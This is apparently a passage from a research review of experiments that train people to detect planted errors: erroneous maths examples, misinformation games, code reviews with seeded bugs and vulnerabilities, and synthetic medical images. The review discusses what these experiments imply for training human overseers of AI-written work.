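Researchers have used planted errors to teach school mathematics. Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014), in *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, gave 208 middle-school pupils online lessons on decimals. One group saw the work of a fictional student who had a common misconception, such as thinking that 0.25 is larger than 0.3 because 25 is larger than 3. These pupils had to identify, explain and correct the error. The other group solved equivalent problems themselves and received feedback.

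The pupils who had worked with errors did better on a delayed test, even though the second group had also spent its time practising the subject.

They were also better at judging whether answers were correct, but these may have been their own answers. The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors*, a summary for teachers, describes pupils judging how well they themselves were doing on the tests. If this is the same measure, it shows that the pupils knew more about their own mistakes. It doesn't show whether they would have caught more of somebody else's, as an overseer must.

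The Learning Scientists add that the benefit held for pupils of varying ability, and that pupils liked the lesson less than those who solved problems liked theirs. A later paper on erroneous examples has a similar point in its title, *More confusion and frustration, better learning*. A trainer who relied on a feedback form might drop the more effective lesson. In the *BMJ* trial, by contrast, trainees expected more improvement than the trial could detect.

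*To err is human, to explain and correct is divine* also reports an advantage on a delayed test, with over 100 students in each group. The similar design and numbers suggest that it describes the same pupils, so it shouldn't count as a second success.

More independent support comes from *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples for Learning* (Durkin, 2009), a trial with 74 pupils aged about nine to eleven. Some compared a correct solution to a decimal problem with an incorrect one, and the others compared two correct solutions. The first group learned correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. Both groups made comparisons, so the incorrect solutions must have contributed to the first group's better results.

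It is less clear how the incorrect examples helped. A later dissertation, *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (Durkin, 2012), offers two explanations. Pupils may learn from comparing the wrong solution with the right one, or just from seeing the misconception. If the comparison is what helps, trainee overseers should see the sound original beside each planted flaw, but this is unnecessary if exposure to the flaw is enough. Durkin also suggests that wrong examples may overwhelm pupils who know little, which fits the earlier advice to start beginners on correct ones.

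Researchers have also differed over how much help to give learners with the errors. Große and Renkl studied erroneous examples in probability without the kind of support that Tsovaltzi and colleagues (2009) later built into an online mathematics course. Tsovaltzi and colleagues included it because students aren't used to learning from erroneous examples. Marking the wrong step lets trainee overseers concentrate on why it is wrong, but it removes the practice in finding errors, which is most of what an overseer does. A course could mark the errors at first and stop once trainees can explain them reliably.

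Adding wrong solutions doesn't always help. In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, undergraduates practised fractions with an online tutor, and mixing in erroneous examples did not improve their learning. Undergraduates may have had fewer misconceptions about fractions to correct than schoolchildren have about decimals. If so, experts may also gain little from a ready-made set of errors, because they are unlikely to share the elementary misunderstandings in it.

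These lessons were all meant to teach mathematics, and the researchers tested pupils on mathematics afterwards. The results support the idea that explaining a planted error has a lasting effect. The studies report no false-alarm rate for pupils checking a stranger's work, so pupils taught this way might also reject more correct solutions.

### Practice on manufactured falsehoods

Research on misleading news does measure whether training improves discrimination or only makes people more suspicious. In the Bad News Game, the trainee acts as the generator, playing someone who spreads misinformation and gains followers by using tricks such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. A reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that players became more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. It separated the two effects using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves.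 Participants rate each headline on a scale, and every point on the scale can serve as a cut-off for calling a headline false. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off produces the curve. The further it bows away from the diagonal line that guessing would produce, the better the discrimination. Unlike d′, this method doesn't require the true and false headlines to follow bell curves of equal width.

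*Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, lists the results of this method for each experiment, with changes measured in standard deviations. In a 2020 experiment with 198 people, for example, players' suspicion rose by 0.47 and their discrimination by 0.09, compared with 0.12 and 0.05 in the control group. Most of the other experiments in the original reanalysis also show a clear rise in suspicion and a small, statistically insignificant improvement in discrimination.

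Two experiments were exceptions. The first, in 2019, had over 14,000 players, whose discrimination between true and false headlines improved by 0.17. But the researchers had made up the false headlines, while the true ones came from heavily reported news that many players would already have known. Players rated the true headlines so highly before the game that a fair measurement was impossible. The same problem can arise in a course on planted flaws if the sound items are familiar textbook proofs and the flawed ones are new.

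The other exception was a 2023 experiment with 1,002 people in India, where discrimination improved by 0.45. Every participant saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 150 Indian participants, about half of whom saw the sets in the reverse order. Neither discrimination nor suspicion changed significantly.

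That result weakens the case for the game but doesn't fully explain the earlier success. If the second set had been easier, participants who saw the headlines in the original order should have improved again. They didn't, and they became more suspicious. But there were only about 75 of them, and each test had just two true headlines, which is very little evidence of whether someone can recognise true ones.

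The main evidence on the other side is still the pooled analysis by Simchon and colleagues, which found better discrimination and no general rise in suspicion. The first finding is easier to reconcile with the individual studies, because most of the changes that Seabrooke and colleagues list are slightly positive, and such a large analysis can detect effects that a study of 200 people would miss. The second is harder to explain, because many of the game experiments showed an increase in suspicion. Some of the difference may come from the videos that Simchon and colleagues included alongside the games. Overall, the evidence suggests that these interventions can improve discrimination a little, and that the game on its own often also makes people more suspicious.

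Feedback seems to shift that balance. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation*, by Leder and colleagues (2024), describes experiments that added exercises with feedback to Bad News and a similar game. Players who did the exercises told true from false better than those who only played, mainly because they became better at recognising real news. In the experiment with 2,558 people that Seabrooke and colleagues list, suspicion rose by 0.35 among those who only played and by 0.16 among those who also got feedback. Discrimination fell by 0.05 in the first group and rose by 0.06 in the second. These changes in discrimination are tiny, but they are in the direction that the psychology of feedback predicts. The results also suggest that a course for overseers should include plenty of sound work and give trainees feedback whenever they wrongly flag it.

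Practice with feedback has failed too. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, assigned 282 people to four groups. Two groups practised sorting true headlines from fake ones with feedback, one of them as a game. A third played Bad News and the fourth did nothing. In the final test, the groups did not differ significantly in discrimination. The trial was probably too small to detect an effect the size of the one Leder and colleagues found, but it should have detected a large one. News may also be a hard subject for this kind of practice, because a false headline can be well formed, whereas the error in a proof or a program is present in the text. Learning why one headline is false may also reveal nothing about the next.

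### From human-made errors to machine-made ones

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues looked for kinds of question that a language model often gets wrong and taught people to recognise them. The lessons helped people anticipate when the model was likely to be wrong, but did not show the same benefit for the combined accuracy of person and model, which earlier research had measured. Someone who knows that a model is bad at arithmetic still has to check its sums. Noticing an error may not be enough either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts agreed less with an AI judge's planted errors than with its correct outputs, yet rarely revised their own ratings.

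*From Solver to Tutor* (2026) describes a collection of mathematics problems for exercises in error analysis. Its makers gave the problems to three small language models, set to vary their answers so that the errors would differ, and usually kept two wrong solutions per problem. Another model then wrote corrections that had to identify the first wrong step. Strictly speaking, the errors are natural rather than seeded, since the small models were meant to solve the problems correctly.

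A weak model's solutions may look different from a strong model's, so a trainee could learn to reject the weaker style without reading the mathematics. To prevent this, the researchers had all the solutions, right and wrong, rewritten in the same step-by-step format. The *BMJ* team had less need for this because they altered papers that other people had written and left most of the text around each error unchanged.

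Older trials are quite informative about machine-made errors of the same kind. A reviewer faces the same task whether a researcher or a language model biases the randomisation in a published trial, and should find it about as hard. The low detection rates in the older trials are therefore a useful warning. *BMJ* reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in papers that contained nine each, and an overseer of AI-made work may have to find a single error in a long document that is otherwise sound.

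The comparison is weaker where the errors differ. The decimal lessons used misconceptions that teachers already knew about, but a language model's mistakes may not resemble a pupil's. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that people miss language models' errors partly because the wording is plausible and checking takes effort, so they fall back on shortcuts. Practice on clumsy human-made errors might not change that habit. The study recommends experiments that vary the feedback and the aids people have for evaluating answers.

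The older trials also gave participants very little training. Each *BMJ* reviewer got one day's teaching or a training package in the post, and saw three papers with seeded errors over most of a year. Expert-made errors are too expensive to provide much more practice than that. A language model could supply a trainee with hundreds of different flaws, each with an explanation, so the modest results at the *BMJ* don't show what practice on that scale would achieve.

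## Controlled experiments with planted bugs in code

Code suits this kind of training unusually well because a test suite (a set of inputs with known correct outputs) can prove that a planted bug makes the code produce wrong outputs. Many experiments use planted bugs only to measure how well people review code. Others give people planted bugs to practise on, but only some of those test whether the practice helped.

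### What reviewers miss when nobody warns them

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. The change contained one of two security flaws, assigned at random, and the reviewers didn't know that the study was about security. One was SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which a program inserts a user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker can add commands of their own. The other also came from a failure to check input, but isn't associated with a well-known attack. The program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one.

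Of the 80 reviewers whose code contained the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%). Of the 66 whose code contained the unchecked number, only 14 found it (21%). The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Sixty of the 146 reviewers (41%) never found their flaw.

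The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug that mishandled an unusual case. In the first review, 76 people found it, but nobody found it in the second. People searching for a security flaw had apparently stopped looking for anything else, and some mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested the effect of instructions more rigorously by assigning them at random. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users of a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can defeat. One group got no special instruction, and the other three were told to look for security problems. Of those three, one also got a general checklist with 22 items,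 and another got a checklist with only the seven items relevant to this code.

| Group | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Told, plus general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Told, plus tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Reviewers caught 12% of the flaws without the instruction and 54% with it. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Neither checklist made a significant further difference, even though both had items that pointed to the two flaws.

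### Training has to beat a one-line instruction

A training course that takes days should work better than a single sentence of instruction. A fair trial of training therefore needs a comparison group that gets the sentence instead, and few trials have one.

The sentence is less useful for general oversight than these results suggest, because it told reviewers what category of flaw to expect. Someone checking AI-written code usually doesn't know whether to expect a security hole, a misread requirement or an arithmetic error. Telling them to look for errors adds nothing, since that is already their job. Naming one category may also draw attention away from the others, as seems to have happened with the ordinary bug in the 2021 experiment.

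Nor do these experiments show what the extra catches cost in false alarms. As in the *BMJ* trial, nobody reviewed sound work.

Even with the instruction, reviewers missed nearly half of the flaws, and training might help them find more. Those who had looked for security problems and still missed the weak scrambling mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognise it. The warning in the earlier experiment likewise helped reviewers find the famous flaw much more than the obscure one. A reminder seems to help people use what they already know, so training would have to teach them to recognise flaws they don't know.

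The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the logged password worked at a bank, where staff get warning emails about this mistake. One person is weak evidence, but practice on planted flaws is supposed to work the same way, by making reviewers familiar with a particular mistake before they meet it in real work.

An automatic review is another cheap alternative to training. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted problems, some of them starting from a review written by ChatGPT. Those who started from ChatGPT's review found significantly more of the minor problems than developers who reviewed unaided, but were no more confident in their work. There was no other significant difference in the problems found.

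### Why AI-written code is hard to review

When a person writes code carelessly, reviewers often notice signs such as inconsistent names or a half-finished comment, and know to slow down. A language model writes in the same tidy style whether or not the logic is right, so reviewers don't get these signs.

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) makes a similar argument. Human programmers go wrong for many reasons, such as overload, overconfidence or an ambiguous specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing. Language models produce whatever is likely to come next, so even their faulty code looks plausible. Spinellis adds that programmers who write code by hand can't get far without understanding the system, whereas someone can approve an AI-written change that has passed its automatic tests without understanding it, and may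 wrongly believe that they do. The argument draws on general psychology, and Spinellis cites no experiments on reviewers of AI-written code.

Research on students supports the point about mistaken understanding. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which students believed they understood AI-written solutions they had not critically evaluated. In the paper's own study of 917 introductory programming students, about 64% of survey respondents agreed that they understood their own code better than AI-written code, and fewer than 6% disagreed, though they might have said the same about another person's code.

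Professional reviewers seem to spend more time on code labelled as AI-generated, but not to read it more closely. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, varying which ones so that they could compare the same code with and without the label. Reviewers spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, and longer jumps are a sign of skimming.

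Khojah and colleagues did not score how many faults the reviewers found, so the extra time may not have helped them find more. The experiment also cannot show how reviewers cope with the fluent style of AI-written code, because none of the code was AI-written.

To reproduce the way good style can hide bugs, a trainer can start with correct AI-written code and have a model introduce one small bug. The two versions then look equally polished, so trainees can tell them apart only by following the logic.

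### One training item, from generation to feedback

The students in Pădurean and colleagues' study described a task in English, and a small OpenAI model wrote the program. Whenever the program was correct, the system secretly asked the same model to add a bug before the student saw it. One task was to sort part of a list. A sound solution looks like this, translated here from C into Python:

```python
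def sort_part(items, start, end):
    # put items[start] to items[end] in ascending order
    for i in range(start, end + 1):
        for j in range(i + 1, end + 1):
            if items[i] > items[j]:
                items[i], items[j] = items[j], items[i]
```

One of the model's most frequent bugs for this task changes where the inner loop starts:

```python
        for j in range(start, end + 1):
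```

The line still looks like part of an ordinary sorting routine. It even matches the line above it, which also begins at `start`.

The system then ran the altered function on its test inputs to confirm that the bug was real. For example, given the list [3, 1, 2], the correct version returned [1, 2, 3] and the altered one returned [3, 2, 1]. The system asked the model for five altered versions each time and used the first one that ran but failed a test. Occasionally none of the five qualified, and the student saw the correct program.

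The learner now judges the function. A simple accept-or-reject verdict would reward a lucky guess, so Pădurean, Denny and Singla (2024), in *BugSpotter*, describe an exercise that demands proof. The learner has to supply an input that exposes the bug, the wrong output that the faulty code will give and the output that a correct program would give. For this function, a learner could answer:

- **Input:** [3, 1, 2], sorting positions 0 to 2
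- **Faulty output:** [3, 2, 1]
- **Correct output:** [1, 2, 3]

A computer can check all three parts by running the two versions. A learner can't pass on suspicion alone. For example, a learner might object that the new loop compares each item with itself, which is true but harmless. That learner has found the right line but not the fault, and will probably predict the wrong output.

After the verdict, the learner sees the changed line and an explanation:

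> The inner loop should look only at positions after `i`. Starting at `start` makes it revisit earlier positions, where the same comparison moves larger items towards the front, so the list ends up in descending order. Starting at `i + 1` fixes this.

HypoCompass, a training system described in *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023), gives learners specific feedback on wrong answers. The learner plays a teaching assistant who helps students simulated by a language model, and chooses an explanation of the bug from several plausible ones. If the choice is right, the simulated student corrects the code. If it is wrong, the simulated student expresses confusion and points out how the code's behaviour contradicts the explanation, and the learner has to think again.

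HypoCompass generates more buggy programs than it needs and records which tests each one fails. It takes the wrong explanations in the list from programs that fail nearly the same tests as the one on the screen, so the learner can't dismiss them at a glance. It also uses these records to choose practice bugs that behave as differently from each other as possible.

A failed test proves that a program has at least one bug, but there may be others. One published BugSpotter example calculates average rainfall, and its recorded bug is that it divides by zero when there are no valid readings. The program also drops the fraction when it divides, so the average of 1 and 2 comes out as 1.00. The instructions asked for one bug per program, but the experts counted an average of 2.36 in GPT-3.5's programs for this problem. BugSpotter can still give credit for the second bug because it checks the learner's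 example by running the code, whereas a system that accepted only the recorded explanation would mark that answer wrong.

A more serious weakness is that this method selects bugs that a test suite can catch. Overseers are most useful for the bugs that tests miss, since code has often passed its automatic tests before a person reviews it. One remedy would be to split the tests into two sets. The learner would see that the code passes the first set, and the trainer would use the second to prove that it is still wrong.

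In BugSpotter and HypoCompass, every program the learner diagnoses starts out with a bug, but a course for overseers also needs functions without bugs.

### Whether practice makes people better at finding bugs

Ma and colleagues tested 19 novice programmers before and after a session with HypoCompass. Scores rose by 11.7%, and the time taken fell by 13.6%. Most of the gain came from questions about explaining bugs, where scores rose by 15.8%, compared with 6.1% on questions about choosing good tests. People wrote the bugs in both tests, and none of those bugs appeared in the practice, so learners could not have succeeded by memorising the model's examples.

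However, the study had no comparison group, and learners took the final test straight after the practice, in the same hour-long session. One of the two practice problems had already appeared in the first test, although the final test used a different problem. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that HypoCompass works better than an hour of ordinary debugging, or that the improvement lasts.

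The evidence that models can supply the exercises is firmer. Ma and colleagues report that an experienced teaching assistant took about an hour to write one set of HypoCompass materials, whereas checking and editing a model's version took 15 minutes. In the BugSpotter study, by Pădurean and colleagues, 741 students each worked on three problems, with bugs made by either a model or an instructor. They did slightly better on the instructor's bugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the researchers had hand-picked the model's exercises for quality, and they did not test whether the exercises improved students' debugging.

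The later study of 917 students also had no learning test, and no group that worked without planted bugs. The task differed slightly from oversight, because when students ran the code they saw a message that it had failed a test. They had to find and repair the bug, but did not have to notice that there was one. They fixed planted bugs far more readily than the model's own mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that success on one predicts success on the other. One student speculated that AI models give wrong answers because errors keep people typing, which was not a lesson the exercise was meant to teach. Pădurean and colleagues call for controlled trials that measure learning and transfer.

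*Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026) randomly assigned students to see either a security flaw planted in their own project or a textbook example. But the study measured the outcome by surveying students on how well they thought they understood the flaw, which may not predict whether they could find such a flaw.

The most informative trial is *Context-Specific Instruction* (Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova, 2025), which followed 44 computer science students over eight weeks. In each of five sessions, students searched a practice program for one planted logic error and were then told where it was and what was wrong. Next, they searched a different program without help. To score a point, they had to identify the exact faulty statement and describe the fault consistently. The last session came after a three-week break.

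All the students practised on planted bugs, but with different guidance. One group had none, and a second had three general guidelines, such as getting an overview of the code first. A third had detailed steps that would apply to any program. The fourth had the same steps written for the particular program, including the file and line where the program starts and the parts worth tracing. Nobody had guidance during the tests.

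The group without guidance found 36% of the bugs at the start and 38% after the break, although its results varied in between. The group with program-specific guidance went from 30% to 80% after one session and was still at 80% after the break. At the end, it took about 14 minutes per test, compared with 31 for the group without guidance. The other two groups finished at 44%.

This result is a problem for the simplest argument for planted flaws, which is that people learn from looking for a known error and promptly being told where it was. The unguided students had both and hardly improved. Seeing a good search laid out on real code seems to have been what helped. Planted bugs were still useful because they gave the guidance a target and made the tests easy to mark. Five practice bugs may also be too few for feedback alone to work, and a model could supply hundreds.

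With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable. After Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the advantage over the unguided group was statistically significant in the third session but not after the break. Students also knew that every program contained exactly one bug, so the trial can't show whether they would wrongly flag correct code.

This trial and the HypoCompass study used new programs or new individual bugs, but the bugs were still logical errors in code that runs, much like the ones in the practice, so neither study clearly tested a new kind of bug. A student who has learned to trace a calculation step by step might be no better than an untrained one at noticing a password in an error log.

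No published trial seems to have trained professional reviewers on planted bugs in AI-written code and then tested them. The student results may not carry over to professionals. The students who improved had lacked a systematic way of reading an unfamiliar program, which many professionals already have. The developers in Braz and colleagues' experiments more often missed flaws because they weren't thinking about security or had never learned about that kind of flaw. A course for professionals should probably spend less time on tracing code and more on unfamiliar kinds of flaw, and its comparison group should at least get the one-line instruction.

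## Controlled experiments with synthetic medical images

Radiology researchers have run randomised trials of a kind that seems to be missing for code. They assigned trainees at random to practise on machine-made abnormalities or to go without. The planted flaw is a sign of disease, such as a tumour, and the sound items are images of healthy patients. Medical papers usually report sensitivity (the hit rate) and specificity (100% minus the false-alarm rate).

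### Residents who put cancers into mammograms

*Simulation training in mammography with AI-generated images* (Rangarajan, Manivannan and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 residents (doctors training in a speciality) took tests in reading mammograms (breast X-rays). Between the tests, 27 practised with a tool that let them insert cancers into mammograms, and the other 23 did not practise. Among those who practised, sensitivity rose by 7.43 percentage points (p = 0.03), accuracy by 6.49 (p = 0.01), and negative predictive value, which is how often they were right when they called a mammogram clear, by 5.05 (p = 0.008).

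The mammograms came from a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one neural network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The lead author's doctoral thesis, Rangarajan (2025), *Utility of Deep Learning in breast cancer imaging in India*, outlines how the tool produces a training case:

1. An encoder compresses a mammogram into a list of numbers, called a latent vector. The generator can turn such a list back into an image.
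2. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the main ways in which these lists differ from one mammogram to another. Each component stands for a visible characteristic, such as how dense the breast tissue is.
3. The tool changes the amount of one component and passes the new list to the generator, which produces a mammogram that differs from the original in that characteristic.
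4. The tool blends a cancer into a chosen part of the image. It uses Poisson blending, which adjusts the pasted patch so that its brightness runs smoothly into the surrounding tissue and leaves no visible edge.

A resident can put the same cancer in several places and see how it stands out against dark, fatty tissue and almost disappears against white, dense tissue. This differs from most practice on planted flaws, because someone who has just inserted a tumour doesn't need to search for it. The residents probably learned more about how cancers look in different surroundings than about how to search for them.

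The paper's abstract gives no figure for specificity, but the other results allow a rough estimate of how it changed, assuming that the reported figures are average changes in percentage points and that both tests had the same mix of cases. Accuracy combines performance on cancers and on healthy images, weighted by how common each is in the test. If half of the test mammograms showed cancer, specificity must have risen by about 5.6 points to produce the reported gain in accuracy. If 30% did, it must have risen by about 6.1. Specificity could have fallen only if more than 87% showed cancer. A rise in specificity would mean that the residents did not simply become more suspicious. But the abstract doesn't list specificity among the significant improvements, so the apparent rise may be due to chance.

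The abstract also doesn't say whether the test mammograms came from real patients. If they were synthetic, some of the gain could come from familiarity with the generator's images. The thesis compares the groups on one test before practice and one after, and lists no delayed test.

The trial is hard to interpret mainly because the control group did nothing in place of the practice. Residents who had spent the same time on a library of real cases with known answers might have improved just as much. The trial therefore gives decent evidence that practice helps, but little evidence on whether generated images are a good way to provide it.

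### Generated images compared with real ones

*Generative adversarial networks synthetic optical coherence tomography images as an education tool* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared real and generated cross-sectional scans of the retina as teaching material. The study randomly assigned 20 medical students and 20 trainee eye doctors to learn from one type or the other. Everyone took the same 30-minute smartphone course, with 12 scans of healthy eyes and 12 of each of three abnormalities. Heat maps showed which parts of a scan most influenced a diagnostic AI model.

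A week later, trainees who had learned from generated scans scored 92.3 on average, and those who had learned from real scans scored 93.2. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect an improvement from training, but not to show that the two kinds of scan teach equally well. The 95% confidence interval calculated from their figures runs from about 5 points in favour of real scans to about 3 in favour of generated ones, so generated scans are unlikely to be much worse for training.

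A smaller difference could have gone unnoticed because both groups scored near the top of the scale. Five minutes after the course, the medical students who had used real scans averaged 91.6 and the other medical students averaged 84.0, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). By the following week, both groups of students averaged 91.4. All the participants took a course and three similar tests, so some of their improvement may have come from taking the tests.

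The generated scans were also realistic. In *Assessment of Generative Adversarial Networks Model for Synthetic Optical Coherence Tomography Images*, two retinal specialists could tell this type of scan from a real one only 59.5% and 53.7% of the time, though other generators produce less convincing scans.

A larger study tested trainees only on real patients' images. In *Using artificial intelligence to improve human performance* (2024), 161 trainee orthoptists, who specialise in eye movement and vision problems, took an online course built from 600 generated wide-field images of the retina, each showing one of five diseases or a healthy eye. The trainees' accuracy on 120 real wide-field images rose from 43.6% to 74.1%. On standard photographs, which the course did not include, it rose from 42.7% to 68.7%. The best published AI model scored 73.3% on the wide-field images but only 40% on the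 standard ones.

Everyone took the course, so the study can't separate the course's effect from that of taking the tests twice. But a gain of 26 to 30 points is large for a repeated test, and it is good evidence that people can learn from generated images and apply what they learned to real ones. The learning transferred to new patients and a new type of photograph, but the diseases were the same six categories as in the course, so the result doesn't show that practice on one kind of flaw helps with another.

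### What novices learn from chest X-rays

Trainees can also improve by memorising the practice images, which doesn't help them with new ones. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) separated memorisation from learning that transfers to new images. Their 60 participants had no medical training and at first did no better than guessing. On each of four days they saw 180 pairs of real chest X-rays, one with a tumour and one without. For each pair, they picked the X-ray they thought had the tumour, learned whether they were right, clicked where they thought the tumour was and then saw its true position.

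The tests were more like a radiologist's job. People saw one X-ray at a time, decided whether the patient had cancer, and got no feedback. Some test images were whole X-rays, some showed only a square the width of the tumour, and some showed everything except that square. The table gives d′ before and after training for the 24 people in the last experiment, who never saw a new image twice.

| Part of the X-ray shown | Practised images | New images |
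|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | −0.11 → 1.14 | 0.08 → 0.74 |
| Tumour only | −0.04 → 0.48 | −0.05 → 0.08 |
| Everything except the tumour | −0.10 → 0.44 | 0.03 → 0.14 |

On whole X-rays, d′ rose by 1.25 for practised images and by 0.66 for new ones, so about half of the improvement transferred. A d′ of 0.74 is still poor, because a reader with no bias toward either answer would catch about 64% of tumours and wrongly flag 36% of healthy X-rays.

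Some of the other half came from cues other than the tumour, as the last row shows. Even with the tumour removed, people could partly tell which practised X-rays belonged to cancer patients, presumably because they remembered an incidental detail, such as a slightly darker rib cage. If a training course reused its practice items in the final test, the test would measure such memories as well as skill.

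Another 12 people saw a larger square, twice the width of the tumour, and this time they improved on both practised and new images. Sha and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is probably the contrast between a tumour and the tissue immediately around it. The mammography tool alters this boundary when it blends a cancer into an image, so residents may learn to look for the wrong thing if the resulting contrast is slightly off.

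Real cancers can also leave signs further from the lesion. Sha and colleagues cite research in which expert mammogram readers could classify a breast as abnormal after the researchers had removed the lesion, or by looking only at the patient's other breast. A cancer pasted into an image of a healthy breast wouldn't come with those signs, so practicing on it couldn't teach anyone to use them.

Subtle tumours were much harder to learn. The X-ray database rates each tumour's visibility from 1 (most subtle) to 5 (most obvious). After four days, the hit rates on new X-rays for levels 1 to 5 were 41%, 49%, 54%, 60% and 66%. The false-alarm rate was also 41%, so the training had no measurable effect for the subtlest tumours. Only about one tumour in thirteen was this subtle, so people had practised on only a handful of them, and the experiment can't show whether a course devoted to subtle tumours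 would work.

The tumour experiment is relevant to the hope that practice will become more effective once a model can supply hundreds of different flaws. Some participants practised on 30 tumour images, seeing each 24 times, and others on 60, seeing each 12 times. Both groups improved by about the same amount on new X-rays. But Sha and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on pelvic fractures, in which practising on more varied images led to greater improvement on new ones. The fractures were easier to see than the tumours, since novices could detect some of them without training. Given these conflicting results, a large supply of different flaws is probably useful but may matter less than it seems.

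There was no untrained group, but retaking a test without feedback is unlikely to have taught people to find tumours they couldn't see at all at first. The final test came straight after the last session, so nobody knows how long the skill lasted.

### Test sets with extra cancers

Fewer than one woman in a hundred who attends routine breast screening has cancer, so trainees who learn only from ordinary screening see few cases. Teachers can use an enriched test set of real mammograms, in which cancers are much more common than usual. *A Simulation Screening Mammography Module Created for Instruction and Assessment* describes a pilot study that used a set of 266 mammograms to compare residents with national benchmarks. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because readers who know that a set contains many cancers have good reason to flag more mammograms than they would in ordinary screening.

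*Surgical and Radiology Trainees' Proficiency in Reading Mammograms* (Wells, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) used a smaller set of 20 cases, six of them with cancer, on an Australian online platform called BREAST. Readers marked and rated any suspicious spots, and could see their scores and the correct answers afterwards. Wells and colleagues say earlier work has shown that such platforms improve radiologists' performance. Their own study tested each trainee only once, so it can't show whether the feedback helped.

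The study does show a likely drawback of learning mostly from flawed items. The 32 radiology trainees had a specificity of 72%, against 35% for the 18 surgical trainees, while their sensitivity did not differ significantly. Wells and colleagues suggest that the surgeons were unused to healthy mammograms, since most they see at work belong to patients who already have a diagnosis.

In dense breasts, the surgical trainees caught 94% of cancers and the radiology trainees caught 83%, but the surgical trainees also wrongly flagged 64% of healthy cases, compared with 29% for the radiology trainees. Treating each group as a single reader gives the surgical trainees a d′ of about 1.2 and a criterion of −0.96, and the radiology trainees a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of −0.20. The groups therefore differ mostly in how readily they flag cases. This was not an experiment, and the two professions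 differ in other ways, but the result suggests that courses like BugSpotter and HypoCompass, in which every item has something wrong with it, may teach people to flag too readily.

### Making the first cases easier

*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a neural network to choose and alter images so that beginners could recognise them more easily. Generators of planted flaws, by contrast, are usually instructed to make the flaws hard to see.

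The network was trained adversarially, which makes it resistant to small, deliberate changes to an image. Networks trained this way tend to rely on features that people can also see. For each image, the network gives every category a score called a logit. Talbot and colleagues found that the logit for the correct category predicts how many people will classify the image correctly, so it can be used to measure difficulty.

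It also shows how to make an image easier to classify. A program calculates which small changes to the pixels would most raise the model's logit for the correct class, and applies them up to a fixed limit. In a test with photographs of animals, each shown for 17 milliseconds, these changes raised people's accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%. Ordinary adjustments to lighting and contrast had no significant effect.

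In the learning experiments, online volunteers learned to name four species of moth, four types of skin lesion or two types of colon tissue. They practised on 128 images with feedback, then took a test on 40 new images that nobody had altered or selected for ease. For the first 16 practice images, the L-WISE group saw only images from the easiest tenth of the collection, with the strongest enhancement. The range of difficulty then widened and the enhancement halved every 16 images. The last 32 practice images were ordinary.

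The L-WISE group scored 60% on moths, compared with 47% for people who had practised on random, unaltered images. On skin lesions the scores were 47% and 38%. Talbot and colleagues describe gains of 33% to 72% across the three tasks, but these percentages are relative to the margin above guessing. The L-WISE group also finished practising 20% to 23% sooner.

Other groups got only part of the treatment, which helps to show why it worked. Guessing would score 25%.

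| Practice images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Selected, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Selected for ease, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| L-WISE (selected and enhanced) | 60% | 47% |

Enhancement worked better when it faded over time. Shuffling the order of the selected images did no harm, and it helped with moths. Beginners seem to have benefited from clear examples, but the evidence that the easiest must come first is mixed. Learners trained with the full L-WISE method were not significantly more accurate than those given only fading enhancement or only shuffled easy images.

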